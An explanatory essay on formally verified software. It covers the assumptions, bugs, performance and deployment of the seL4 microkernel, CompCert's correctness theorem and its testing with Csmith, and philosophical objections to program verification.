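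The confidentiality theorem holds only if the system switches off every interrupt except the timer's, so device drivers have to repeatedly check their devices for activity. The theorem also doesn't cover timing, so a program may be able to work out what another program left in the processor's cache by measuring how long its own memory accesses take.

### Checking the compiler's output

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, GCC, translated the kernel correctly. The team first tried replacing GCC with the verified compiler CompCert, but the kernel crashed, even though its C code had been verified. The script for the linker, the tool that joins compiled pieces into one program, relied on GCC behavior that the C standard does not guarantee. The problem was easy to fix.

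The team then checked GCC's output instead. For each C function, one tool used the Cambridge ARM model to turn the compiled machine instructions into a mathematical function, and another converted that mathematical function and the C version into graphs of the same form. The team then used SMT solvers, which decide many logical formulas automatically, to try to prove that the machine version does only what the C version allows. To handle loops, the tool looked for points where the two versions correspond and used induction from one such point to the next.

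With GCC's milder optimisation setting, `-O1`, the check succeeded for every function in the original proof except those that use special hardware instructions. With `-O2`, the stronger setting the kernel normally uses, it had succeeded for only 214 of 266 functions by 2014. Using `-O1` instead makes an ordinary message about 15% to 17% slower, and a message on the kernel's optimised path 38% slower. The check exposed small differences between the team's model of C and GCC's, but no compiler bugs that affected the kernel. The developers had already encountered such bugs and worked around them.

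### What the proof still assumes

What remains unproved includes some of the kernel's own code. The table follows the list of assumptions in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* and gives an example of how each could fail.

| Assumption | Possible failure |
|---|---|
| The hardware works as modelled | A cosmic ray flips a bit in memory |
| About 340 lines of ARM assembly are correct | The kernel restores the wrong value when it switches programs |
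| About 1,200 lines of boot code start the kernel in a valid state | Two objects overlap from the beginning |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly, including the one for address translations | The processor uses an old translation and writes to the wrong place |
| Devices that write to memory directly are absent or behave properly | A network card overwrites the kernel |

Boot code and assembly together make up between a sixth and a fifth of the kernel, depending on the version. The developers review and test this code instead of proving it correct. The kernel's own memory accesses go through virtual memory translation, and the team proved the conditions that it believes make this safe. But the proof assistant does not check that the list of conditions is complete, so the team could have left one out.

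A short list of assumptions is much easier to inspect than a whole kernel. An error in the proof checker is less of a concern, because only a small part of Isabelle/HOL has to be correct for its proofs to be valid, and a separate program can recheck them.

### Were the claims too strong?

In July 2014, the defence contractor General Dynamics and the seL4 researchers published a white paper, *Mathematically Verified Software Kernels* (Potts, Bourquin and colleagues 2014), which claimed a "complete proof chain" from security properties down to the executable code. Victor Yodaiken, who helped develop the real-time operating system RTLinux, complained in a blog post, *A claimed validated operating system* (vy 2014), that it was "not at all clear exactly what was validated". As far as he could tell, the team had shown that about 8,000 lines of microkernel met a specification in Hoare logic, and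 had not verified any device drivers.

Yodaiken's summary is roughly right, though the specification is a state machine and Hoare logic is a tool for reasoning about it. The complaint about clarity is hard to sustain against Klein and colleagues, who state each theorem and spend pages on its assumptions. It is a fairer criticism of the white paper by Potts and colleagues, even though their first recommendation is that everyone who claims to have verified a system should state all the limitations. They wrote that checking the machine code had reduced the assumptions to the correctness of the hardware model, but in the same year Klein and colleagues were still assuming that the assembly, the boot code and the cache management were correct. The check of the compiled code also left out some functions, so the chain of proof was incomplete.

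Yodaiken was also right about drivers. The team deliberately left them out of the proof, because drivers on seL4 are ordinary programs and the proof holds whatever an ordinary program does. The exception is a driver for a device that writes to memory directly, since it can tell the device to overwrite the kernel. The kernel contains one driver of its own, for the timer. The boot code sets it up, and the team proved only that the kernel responds correctly to each tick. The proof addresses the worry that a faulty driver will bring down the kernel, but it doesn't show that the driver itself works. If a drone's motor-control software fails, the drone will crash even though the kernel keeps running.

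June Andronick, a co-author of the white paper, later gave the seL4 community much the same warning. In her 2022 slides, *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, she calls seL4 "the most verified microkernel" but cautions that inappropriate claims could have serious consequences in real systems.

### The bugs that the proof exposed

The first refinement proof, between the abstract and executable specifications, led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes fixed bugs in the design or its algorithms, and the rest made the proof easier. A failed proof showed only that the two specifications disagreed, so people had to decide which one was wrong, and often it was the abstract one.

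Some of these bugs were missing checks on user input. Others were side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation, or assumptions that did not always hold. The team also found a surprising number of typos, even though it had tested the executable specification fairly well by running programs on it.

Before the second proof began, people using the C code in several student projects and developers adapting it to Intel processors had found 16 bugs. The proof then exposed 144 more. None of these were deep, because the programmers had worked from a detailed design that was already verified. They had mistyped or misread something, or changed one piece of code and forgotten another that depended on it. For example, ARM's interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting. Most of the kernel handled this correctly, but one piece of code compared the value with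 NULL, which is zero, and so would have treated 0xFF as an interrupt. Many of the 144 bugs could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

The 144 bugs amount to about 17 per thousand lines of C. That rate is high, but the code was new, and a few student projects would not have tested it thoroughly.

### Bugs found since 2009

A better comparison is code that the same team wrote but did not prove at first. Most messages between programs are short and simple, and seL4 handles them through an optimised route called the fastpath. This is 287 lines of performance-critical code that the 2009 proof did not cover. An engineer later verified it and found a small number of bugs in the process. They occurred in rare cases, and fixing them required extra checks on arguments. The sample is small, and the fastpath is trickier than average code, but the result suggests that the skill of an unusually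 careful team was not enough to remove such bugs without a proof.

Klein and colleagues write that once a kernel is verified, developers no longer have to fix implementation bugs, which is otherwise a common kind of change. Nobody appears to have published a bug in the verified C code that contradicts the theorem. The reported problems lie in the theorem's assumptions or in kernel versions it does not cover. On one development board, for instance, the kernel kept receiving interrupts that it had switched off, which is impossible in the hardware model.

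Two fixes that the developers announced in 2024 illustrate both kinds of problem. On ARM processors, the kernel had been erasing memory without ensuring that the erasure reached main memory, so a program that bypassed the caches could still read the old contents. This violated the proof's assumption about cache management. The other fix was for a null pointer that let a program crash the kernel in a version that combined several cores with virtual machines, a combination nobody had verified. The proof rules out this kind of crash in the versions it covers.

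Heiser notes in a more recent article, also titled *seL4*, that outsiders have found critical vulnerabilities in commercial systems built on unverified microkernels, including QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx. The contrast is only weak evidence in seL4's favour, because those products include much more than a kernel, which gives attackers more to search, and QNX at least is far more widely used, which gives them more reason to search it.

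### Messages and interrupts

The verified kernel is nearly as fast as related unverified kernels at delivering messages, the job that matters most for a microkernel. On a 532 MHz ARM processor, it took 227 cycles, or about 0.43 microseconds, to deliver a short message. OKL4, a commercial L4 kernel whose fastpath is hand-written assembly, took 206 cycles on the same processor, and the best unverified version of seL4 took 188.

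Verification made messages somewhat slower, but not dramatically. The fastpath took 224 cycles before verification. Adding the missing argument checks raised this to 259, and further optimisation brought it down to 227. According to Klein and colleagues, the optimisations in the 188-cycle version could also be verified, but many of them bring small gains on one particular chip and may not be worth the work.

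seL4 is weaker on interrupt response time. An airbag controller, for example, needs a guarantee that its software will start within a fixed time after a sensor fires, whatever else is running. The first analysis of seL4 found a worst-case delay of about one second. After redesigning several operations, the developers could guarantee a response within 481 microseconds, and the longest delay they measured was 95 microseconds. Half a millisecond is good enough for many real-time systems but not all. Some of the changes were still unverified in 2014.

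This delay is largely due to the proof. Checking for waiting interrupts at more points would shorten it, but the kernel may stop halfway through an operation at each one, and the verifiers must prove that other programs can safely use the kernel in that state. The team estimated that without the proof it could reduce the worst case to about 60 microseconds, compared with 41 for QNX. Klein and colleagues suggest that other kernels that promise very short delays probably contain concurrency bugs, since their developers face the same complexity without a proof. That is plausible, but they offer no count of such bugs.

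### Attacks on a helicopter

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the best-known trial of seL4 in a working vehicle. Its programme on hack-resistant vehicles, High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), hired professional attackers to break into vehicles before and after researchers rebuilt the vehicles' software. One HACMS project, Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models (SMACCM), worked on a small quadcopter and on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself.

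In 2013, the attackers gained enough access to the original helicopter's computers that they could have crashed it or sent it wherever they wanted. The SMACCM researchers then moved the software on its mission computer onto seL4 in stages, and put less trusted parts, such as the camera software, in separate virtual machines. In a later test, the attackers began with full control of the camera's virtual machine. They could crash the virtual machine, but they could not break out of it or disturb the flight. They also failed to break into the rebuilt quadcopter, although they had its source code.

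In February 2017 the helicopter took off from a Boeing site in Arizona with a safety pilot on board. During the flight, malicious camera software and a virus from a USB stick plugged in during maintenance attacked the mission computer. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter flew its route safely and the pilot never touched the controls.

These results are impressive, but they do not isolate the effect of the proof, because the researchers changed many things at once. They separated components that had previously shared everything, and they wrote the quadcopter's flight software in new languages that prevent common memory errors. The original helicopter was also an easy target because its designers had considered safety but not attackers. Putting the camera software in its own virtual machine on a good unverified microkernel might have stopped the same attackers, but HACMS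 did not test this.

### Processors and products covered today

The theorem applies only to particular versions of seL4. The proofs reach the compiled code on 32-bit ARM (ARMv7) and 64-bit RISC-V processors, according to *The seL4 verification project* by Trustworthy Systems, the Sydney group that developed the kernel. The RISC-V work went quickly by the standards of the field, with Heiser announcing the proof of the C code in June 2020, the check of the compiled code in May 2021 and the integrity proof in August 2021. On 64-bit ARM and Intel processors, which run most phones, laptops and servers, the correctness proofs had reached the C code by 2025 but not the compiled code.

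The multicore version of seL4 was still unverified in 2025. This is a serious gap because most processors that can run a large operating system now have more than one core. Users can either run the verified kernel on a single core or give up the guarantee. The group has also been working on timing leaks and on a proof that the kernel correctly manages the cache for address translations, which would remove one of the assumptions in the table.

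Potts and colleagues say that their earlier kernels run on more than 2 billion devices, but those kernels are unverified relatives of seL4, so their use is not evidence for the proof. seL4 itself has fewer users. Australian defence researchers used it to build a device that lets one screen safely display windows from networks with different levels of secrecy, and the Chinese carmaker NIO uses it in its vehicle operating system, SkyOS. Failure records from such products would be better evidence of reliability than staged attacks, but their makers do not seem to have published any.

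## The CompCert compiler and how it fared under testing

Compilers are easier to compare than kernels, because a tester can give the same C program to a dozen of them and see whether the results agree. Researchers at the University of Utah did this for three years. The compilers they tested included CompCert, most of which Xavier Leroy and his colleagues had proved correct.

### How a compiler can spoil a correct program

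This function should return 0, because 1 is not greater than 255:

```
int foo (void) {
  signed char x = 1;
  unsigned char y = 255;
  return x > y;
}
```

*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that the version of GCC included with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 compiled a C function that should return 0 so that it returned 1. This is a wrong-code bug, in which the compiler silently produces a program that does something other than what its source specifies. Reading the source would not reveal the fault, and a proof about the source would remain valid but would not describe the program that runs.

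Many such bugs come from optimisations. For example, a compiler can shorten `(x == c1) || (x < c2)` to `x < c2` if the constant c1 is less than c2. One version of the LLVM compiler applied this rule to `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` and dropped the test for zero. The rule was right, but LLVM checked its condition by comparing 0 with −3 as unsigned numbers, and −3 as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. Yang and colleagues found that faulty checks of whether an optimisation was safe to apply were the most common cause of the wrong-code bugs they examined.

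Compiler bugs matter less to people who only test their software, because the tests run the compiled program and can expose the compiler's mistakes along with the programmer's. Leroy points out in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* that these bugs matter much more to people who prove things about source code. Makers of safety-critical software have often dealt with the risk by switching off all optimisation and reviewing the assembly code by hand, which is expensive and makes the programs slow.

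### What the theorem promises

CompCert translates C into assembly code. Its theorem is about observable behaviour, meaning whether a program finishes, runs forever or goes wrong, and its inputs and outputs along the way. Ordinary arithmetic is not observable, so the compiler may rearrange it.

The compiled program need not have exactly the same possible behaviours as the source, because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler. In *CompCert*, Leroy, Blazy and colleagues (2016) give the example of a program that adds the results of two functions, f and g, each of which prints its own name. The C standard lets the compiler call either function first, so the program may print `fg` or `gf`. CompCert calls g first, so the compiled program can only print `gf`.

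The source may also contain undefined behaviour, such as writing past the end of an array, for which the C standard permits any result. If the program never uses the array again, CompCert may delete the bad write, and the compiled program then runs normally even though the source is faulty.

The theorem allows for both. Write S for the source program, C for the compiled one, and C ⇓ B for "C can run with behaviour B". Then:

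If compiling S succeeds and produces C, and S has no undefined behaviour, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

This is refinement again, with the source program as the more abstract description. If someone proves that every behaviour of S meets a specification, then every behaviour of C meets it too, so nobody has to repeat the proof for the assembly code.

Both conditions limit the theorem's guarantee. A compiler that rejected every program would satisfy the theorem, so only testing can show that CompCert accepts the programs people want to compile. The theorem also gives no guarantee for a source program that can divide by zero or overrun an array, as many C programs can.

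### From C to assembly in small steps

CompCert compiles C to assembly in 20 passes, through a series of intermediate languages. The table shows the main steps that the proof covers.

| From | To | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| CompCert C | Clight | Assignments and calls move out of expressions, which fixes their order |
| Clight | C#minor | Type conversions and address calculations become explicit |
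| C#minor | Cminor | Some local variables get a place in memory |
| Cminor | CminorSel | The compiler selects operations that the processor offers |
| CminorSel | RTL | Nested statements become a graph of simple instructions |
| RTL | RTL | Most optimisations happen here |
| RTL | LTL | Variables move into processor registers or stack slots |
| LTL | Linear | The graph becomes a list with jumps |
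| Linear | Mach | Stack slots get fixed positions |
| Mach | Asm | Assembly instructions replace the remaining operations |

Every language in the chain has its own formal semantics, so the team could prove the passes correct one at a time. Leroy calls the compiler itself unremarkable, since it uses textbook techniques from the early 1990s. The number of languages is unusually large, but many differ only slightly, and he found small differences easier to reason about.

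### Proving one optimisation

Suppose a program in one of the later languages contains these three lines:

```
1: a := x + 1
2: b := x * 2
3: return a
```

Nothing reads b, so the compiler can replace line 2 with an instruction that does nothing. It finds such lines by working backwards and tracking which variables are live, meaning the program may still read their current values. Just before line 3, only a is live. Line 2 assigns to b, which is not live afterwards, so the line is useless. Line 1 overwrites a and reads x, so before line 1 only x is live.

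To prove that this is safe, the verifier again needs a relation between the states of the two programs that every step preserves. One that works is that both programs are at the same line, their memory is the same, and every live variable has the same value in both. Requiring all variables to be equal would be too strong, because if x is 5, then after line 2 the original program has b = 10, while the optimised one still has whatever b held before.

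At line 1 both programs read x, which is live and therefore has the same value in both, so both set a to 6. At line 2 the original changes only b, which is not live afterwards, so the relation still holds. At line 3 both return a, which is live, so they return the same number. CompCert's proof applies this argument to every kind of instruction in an arbitrary program. Leroy says the rest is routine once the relation is right.

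The proof would not allow the compiler to delete line 2 if that line printed something, because the original program would then produce output that the optimised one did not, and their steps would no longer match. Counting too many variables as live is harmless, since the compiler only misses an optimisation. The verifier therefore has to prove that the analysis never leaves out a live variable, not that its answer is the best possible.

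In the seL4 proof, the verifiers matched each step of the concrete program with a step of the abstract one. Leroy's proof works in the opposite direction, from the source program to the compiled one, which is usually easier. This is enough because the compiled program is deterministic, meaning it has only one possible behaviour for the same inputs. Proving that it can do what the source does therefore rules out any other behaviour.

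GCC once got a similar deletion wrong:

```
static int g[1];
static int *p = &g[0];
static int *q = &g[0];

int foo (void) {
  g[0] = 1;
  *p = 0;
  *p = *q;
  return g[0];
}
```

Both pointers point to `g[0]`, so `foo` should return 0. GCC mistakenly treated `q` as a pointer to read-only memory, so it assumed that writing through `p` could not change `*q`. It deleted `*p = 0` as useless, and `foo` returned 1. Proving that pass correct would have required showing that nothing reads the deleted value, which was impossible with this analysis.

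### Checking a pass instead of proving it

Some compiler passes are hard to prove correct, but their output is easy to check. Register allocation is an example. Before this pass, a program may use any number of temporary variables, but a processor has only a few dozen registers at most. Two temporaries that are live at the same time generally cannot share a register. Finding a good assignment is a version of graph colouring, a hard problem for which compilers use intricate heuristics.

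Leroy wrote CompCert's register allocation heuristic as unproved code and added a small checker that he proved correct. The checker examines each pair of temporaries that must not share a register, and if any pair does, the compiler stops with an error.

A proof of a compiler pass covers every program in advance. If a checker validates the pass's output instead, a bug in the heuristic can still stop a program from compiling, but it cannot produce wrong code. The seL4 team extended this idea, known as translation validation, to a whole compiler when it checked GCC's output. That requires a much more powerful checker, because the tool must infer what a complete set of optimisations has done.

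### Random programs with only one right answer

The Utah researchers used fuzzing, which means testing a program with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. For a compiler, the inputs are programs. But a randomly generated C program will probably contain undefined behaviour, and then two compilers can produce different results without either being wrong. The 1999 C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, for which it allows several results.

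Their tool, Csmith, avoids these while it builds a program. It adds one fragment at a time and tracks what each pointer may point to and which variables each expression may read or write. If it is about to generate `p + func()` and `func` might change `p`, it discards the call and tries something else, because the result could depend on which part runs first. It wraps arithmetic that might overflow in small functions that check the operands first, and it forces array indices into range.

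Each generated program prints a checksum of its global variables at the end. Yang and colleagues compiled the program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. If one differed, they presumed the majority was right. This method would fail if most compilers made the same mistake, but they never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output.

In three years the researchers reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Five of the compilers were commercial, and in each they found crashes and wrong code within a few hours. Every compiler they tested, including CompCert, crashed on some valid program and silently miscompiled another.

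Most of the bugs were in GCC and LLVM. A compiler's front end reads the source, its middle end does most of the optimisation, and its back end produces code for a particular processor.

| Part of the compiler | GCC bugs | LLVM bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Front end | 0 | 10 |
| Middle end | 49 | 75 |
| Back end | 17 | 74 |
| Not classified | 13 | 43 |
| Total | 79 | 202 |

Some of the bugs that Csmith's random programs exposed also affected real software. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release, and on eight occasions application developers independently ran into a wrong-code bug that Csmith had already found. Other bugs would surely never arise in a real program. Switching off optimisation did not avoid every bug, since 4 of the GCC bugs and 19 of the LLVM bugs appeared without it.

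The compilers' own test suites had missed all these bugs. Adding 10,000 random programs to GCC's suite raised line coverage only from 75.13% to 75.58%, so many of the bugs were probably in lines that the existing tests already ran.

### What Csmith found in CompCert

Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time on CompCert. The first wrong-code bug they found was in the compilation of this function:

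```
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is a signed integer, either 0 or 1, so the comparison is always true and `bar` should return 1. CompCert 1.6 produced code that returned 0, as an unsigned comparison would. This bug and five others like it were in front-end code that nobody had proved correct. Leroy responded partly by extending the proof to C's implicit type conversions.

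Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal semantics of the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the offset −44,432, which does not fit in the instruction's 16-bit field. The semantics did not include this limit, so the proof succeeded despite the error. The assembler rejected the instruction, so no wrong program resulted. Csmith also made CompCert crash a few times, which the theorem permits.

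In CompCert, the researchers found none of the middle-end bugs that they had seen in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, its development version was the only one in which Csmith could no longer find wrong-code errors.

This is some of the best evidence that proof removes bugs, but it does not settle how much of the difference came from the proof. CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it has fewer chances to get one wrong. Simplicity alone does not seem to be enough, though, since Yang and colleagues reported that TCC, a small compiler that barely optimises, was much buggier than GCC and LLVM. The contrast inside CompCert between a faulty unproved front end and a clean proved middle also suggests that the proof helped, but this evidence is weaker than it may appear because the same team did not write both parts from scratch. The early front end was based on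 CIL, an existing library in which Csmith also found bugs.

### Later tests

John Regehr, who helped write Csmith, later tested CompCert again, using two versions from 2013. By then CompCert could replace a function call with the function's body, an optimisation called inlining that Leroy had once told him would be very difficult to verify. Regehr compiled a million random programs with version 2.0 and another million with version 2.1, using a lot of inlining in the second test. He found no cases where CompCert generated wrong code.

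For comparison, Regehr tested GCC and Clang, LLVM's C compiler, with optimisation off. They did almost as well, with one wrong-code bug in GCC in the first million programs and none in either compiler in the second million. He says there is still reason to use CompCert, because it produces faster code than the other two do without optimisation, and he would expect them to miscompile a few programs in a million with optimisation on.

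Testing a million programs reveals little about differences that small. A compiler that passes them all could still fail on about three in a million. In the 2011 study, LLVM 2.8 already had a wrong-code rate of about two in a million with optimisation on, after its developers had fixed the bugs found with Csmith. The six years of processor time spent testing CompCert are therefore better evidence of its reliability than the retest.

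Leroy replied to Regehr that support for 64-bit integers had added new cases everywhere in the newer versions, and that Csmith had found several missing ones, which made the compiler stop with an internal error. These errors did not contradict the theorem, but a user would still have been unable to compile the program.

One fuzzer may find compiler bugs that another misses. In *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs* (2014), Vu Le, Mehrdad Afshari and Zhendong Su took existing programs, ran them on a chosen input and removed statements that had not executed. Removing those statements should not change the result for that input, so a different result means the compiler has a bug. In eleven months they found 147 confirmed bugs in GCC and LLVM, most of them wrong-code bugs, although both teams had been fixing bugs found with Csmith for years.

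### What the proof leaves trusted

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviews everything that could make CompCert produce wrong code despite its proof, and the bugs that people had found. None of those bugs were in the verified parts.

At the start of the chain, CompCert relies on an ordinary preprocessor and on an unproved step that simplifies the parsed program and adds types. One bug there concerned this line, in a program that also had a three-byte global array called t:

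`char t[]={1,2,3,4}, s[sizeof(t)];`

The array s should have four bytes, because the t just declared has four. CompCert gave s three bytes, the size of the global t. The formal semantics of C also has to be trusted, because nobody can prove that it agrees with a standard written in English.

Most of the bugs were at the other end of the compiler, in unproved code that takes the data structure representing assembly code from the verified passes, expands some of its operations into several instructions, and prints the result as text. On some processors this code printed the operands of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. The code for copying a block of memory mixed up registers on four kinds of processor and produced incorrect programs that the assembler accepted. Random testing revealed that an experimental version of CompCert for another processor printed "and" instead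 of "nand".

Some subtler errors were harmless when people found them. The semantics lists which registers each expanded operation overwrites, and several lists were incomplete. CompCert happened not to keep anything important in the omitted registers, but somebody could have added an optimisation that did, proved it correct, and produced a compiler that generated wrong code.

The theorem also assumes that `malloc`, the C function that requests memory, never fails. So a proved optimisation could in principle delete a program's check for running out of memory, though Monniaux and Boulmé know of none that does. The theorem does not cover calls between CompCert's code and code from other compilers, which may pass data differently.

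CompCert's developers wrote the verified parts in Rocq's programming language, and Rocq converts them to OCaml, an ordinary language, before they can run. Neither that conversion nor the OCaml compiler has been proved correct. People find about one critical bug a year in Rocq itself, but a user is unlikely to hit one by accident and prove something false without noticing. Monniaux and Boulmé found no CompCert bug from any of these sources, and they complain that academics give these sources a lot of attention while the printing code lacks systematic tests.

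They also write that people have found many orders of magnitude fewer bugs in CompCert than in ordinary compilers. Raw counts exaggerate the difference, since CompCert is smaller and has far fewer users to report bugs. *Formally verified compilation*, from the German company AbsInt, which sells CompCert, wrongly cites the Csmith study as evidence that the external preprocessors, assemblers and linkers are robust. The passage it quotes is about the middle end, which the proof covers.

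### Speed, effort and licence

On PowerPC and ARM processors, code compiled by CompCert runs at least twice as fast as code compiled by GCC without optimisation. Leroy and colleagues found it about 10% slower than GCC 4's code at the first optimisation level, 15% at the second and 20% at the third. On 32-bit Intel processors, which have few registers, it was about 20% slower even at the first level. CompCert lacked the loop optimisations that matter most for large numerical calculations.

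The proof had taken about three person-years by 2009 and six by 2016, when it had grown to 100,000 lines of Rocq. In the 2009 version, 14% of the lines were the compiler's algorithms, 10% were definitions of the languages, and 76% were proof, or more than five lines of proof for each line of compiler. Writing the compiler in Rocq's language saved effort because the team could reason about its functions directly, without needing Hoare logic to connect the code to its specification.

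The source code is public, but INRIA, the French research institute where Leroy developed CompCert, states in its licence notice that the compiler "is not free software". People may use it without charge for research, teaching and evaluation, but companies that want to use it in products buy a licence from AbsInt. Some parts are open source, and the CompCert project moved these to a more permissive licence in 2021.

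### Use in aircraft and nuclear power stations

Airbus took an early interest in CompCert. *Formally verified optimizing compilation in ACG-based flight control software*, by Bedin França, Blazy and colleagues, evaluates the compiler for flight control programs in the most demanding safety category. Leroy and colleagues report that compiling a complete Airbus flight control program with CompCert significantly reduced the size of the code and its guaranteed worst-case running time.

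The German engine maker MTU uses CompCert for the software that controls emergency diesel generators in nuclear power stations. The generators must supply electricity for control and cooling if the grid fails. New bugs kept appearing in MTU's previous compiler, and engineers had to assess each one and sometimes change their code to avoid it. In *CompCert*, Kästner, Barrho and colleagues (2018) report that the switch required only one change to the C source and cut the worst-case load on the processor by about 28%. MTU had run the old compiler with optimisation off for safety, so the gain came from optimisations it had not previously trusted a compiler to make.

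MTU supplemented the theorem with other checks. Its engineers used the static analyser Astrée to show that the source had no undefined behaviour, a public test suite to check the unproved parts, and the tool Valex to compare the final program with CompCert's assembly code. They also kept to a subset of C and tested the finished system on a simulator.

Early in 2026, CompCert passed qualification for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72, two regional airliners. AbsInt's *Successful qualification of CompCert for the Multi-Function Computer New Generation* (2026) describes this as the first time that developers of critical aviation software could claim certification credit for their choice of compiler. With that credit, formal verification of the source can replace some of the tests they would otherwise have to run on the compiled program. AbsInt sells CompCert, and its announcement concerns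 cost and certification, not failures in flight, but it does show that regulators now give the proof some weight.

### Why most programmers still use GCC or LLVM

CompCert compiles only C, and much existing software is in C++. In 2011, Yang and colleagues found it hard to imagine a verified compiler for the next version of C++, because the draft standard was so complex. CompCert also can't compile a lot of C software, because programmers write for their system's standard compiler and use its extensions. Monniaux and Boulmé note that many Linux programs fail to compile even with GCC when some of its extensions are turned off.

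A verified compiler is also harder to keep up to date. GCC and LLVM have large communities that constantly add optimisations, language features and support for new processors. Anyone who adds an optimisation to CompCert must also supply a proof, or at least a proved checker, and few compiler developers know how to write either. The licence is another reason for companies not to contribute.

A verified compiler offers little benefit for ordinary software, because most failures come from mistakes in the program rather than the compiler, and testing has made the popular compilers better. Yang and colleagues estimated that each bug they found cost under $1,000 to find, or less than about $325,000 in total. That is perhaps no more than the salaries for six person-years of proof work, and millions of GCC and LLVM users benefited without changing compilers.

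Some engineers must convince a regulator that their compiler has not introduced a fault. If they would otherwise switch optimisation off, CompCert can make their programs twice as fast. Engineers who already trust GCC's optimiser would get slower code by switching to CompCert.

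## Why verified systems still contain bugs

By 2022, people had found several bugs in the code around CompCert's verified parts, but none in the verified parts themselves. Critics of verification had expected worse results. In 1979 three computer scientists argued that nobody would ever have good reason to believe a long proof about a program, and in 1988 a philosopher argued that no proof could establish what a physical machine will do. Verified systems now have enough recorded bugs to test both arguments.

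### Proofs that nobody reads

*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) begins by explaining that mathematicians become confident in a theorem after colleagues have refereed the proof, retold it in their own words, found other proofs and used the result elsewhere without running into contradictions. Publication alone is not enough, because many published proofs are wrong. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours suffice for any map stood for eleven years before another mathematician found the flaw.

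De Millo and colleagues argued that proofs about programs would not get that kind of attention, because they are long, shallow and useful for only one program. A proof about the French national railway's payroll program, for example, would have to cover more than 3,000 pay rates, including separate ones for uphill and downhill. Nobody would choose to read it, so people could only accept it blindly or ignore it. They did not expect automation to help. They wrote that even if someone built an automatic verifier, it would reject every real program, since every large program has faults.

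In the 1977 version of *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis also considered having a person and a machine work together, the approach later used to verify seL4 and CompCert. They dismissed the idea because the person would still make mistakes that no community would review.

People who use a proof assistant often make mistakes, but the machine checks every step and rejects the invalid ones. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, quote Maurer's 1979 comparison of verifiers to compilers, which people trust without reading the machine code they produce. They also point out that human review has limits. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. They believed the proof but could not check it thoroughly, and Hales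 then started a project to check it by machine.

The seL4 and CompCert proofs also refute the prediction that nobody would verify a program large enough to be useful. Leslie Lamport answered the 1979 paper in a *Letter to the Editor*. He thought it made excellent observations but offered a false choice between sensible engineering without verification and a kind of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification wanted.

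One of those observations has survived. What people want from a program is informal and a specification is formal, so the step from one to the other cannot be a formal proof. Maurer conceded this, saying that showing a program correct takes a formal step and an informal one, and that neither is valid without the other. Another *Letter to the Editor* (1979), from a developer of statistical software, divided software errors into implementation bugs and specification errors. Proofs against a specification can remove the first kind but may leave the second.

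De Millo and colleagues added that a proof is worth little unless the specification and the program are independent. In practice, people revise both until the two match. The seL4 verifiers, for example, often changed their abstract specification when a proof failed. A person has to judge whether such a change corrects the specification or merely makes it allow a bug in the program, because a proof assistant cannot check this.

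People still need to read the specification of verified software, but they can skip the proof. Mathematicians are now in the same position. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) discusses 290 theorems that OpenAI published with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code neither states nor proves the main theorem of the accompanying paper. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might assume that it proved the main theorem.

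In the 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues also warned of a "Titanic effect", in which people who trust a proof may drop their other precautions. The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors because they expected every Euclid program to be verified.

### Proofs and physical machines

The philosopher James Fetzer made a more radical objection in *Program verification* (1988). An algorithm is a logical structure, so people can prove things about it. But a program in a computer's memory is part of a physical process, so logic alone cannot establish whether the machine does what the algorithm prescribes. Fetzer concluded that verification as a completely reliable guarantee of performance was "not even a theoretical possibility".

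A letter to the journal, headed *Editorial Process Verification*, replied that Fetzer had misrepresented the field, because verification was never meant to give an absolute guarantee. Lawrence Paulson created Isabelle, the proof assistant used to verify seL4. In *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (2025), he answers that mathematics is remarkably good at describing the physical world.

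Fetzer was right that a proof applies to a real machine only if the model of the machine is accurate, and only observation can show that. This is why the Cambridge researchers tested their definition of ARM processors against real chips. But this limit applies to all engineering. An engineer who calculates the load on a bridge is also reasoning about a model, and the calculation is still useful. Testing has a similar limit, since a test shows only what one machine did on one occasion.

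### Sixteen bugs in three distributed systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that other researchers had verified. In these systems, several servers hold copies of the same data and must keep them consistent even when messages are lost or a server crashes. The servers follow a set of rules called a protocol, which is notoriously hard to get right.

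IronFleet and Verdi make a group of servers behave like a single one, using the protocols MultiPaxos and Raft respectively. Chapar stores values under keys and is meant to provide causal consistency, which means that anyone who sees an effect can also see its cause. All three were research prototypes.

The researchers read the code and specifications, listed each system's assumptions, and looked for false ones. They also used a fuzzer to disturb the network and the file system. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the others, and they also checked for bugs known from unverified systems. They spent more than eight months looking specifically for protocol bugs.

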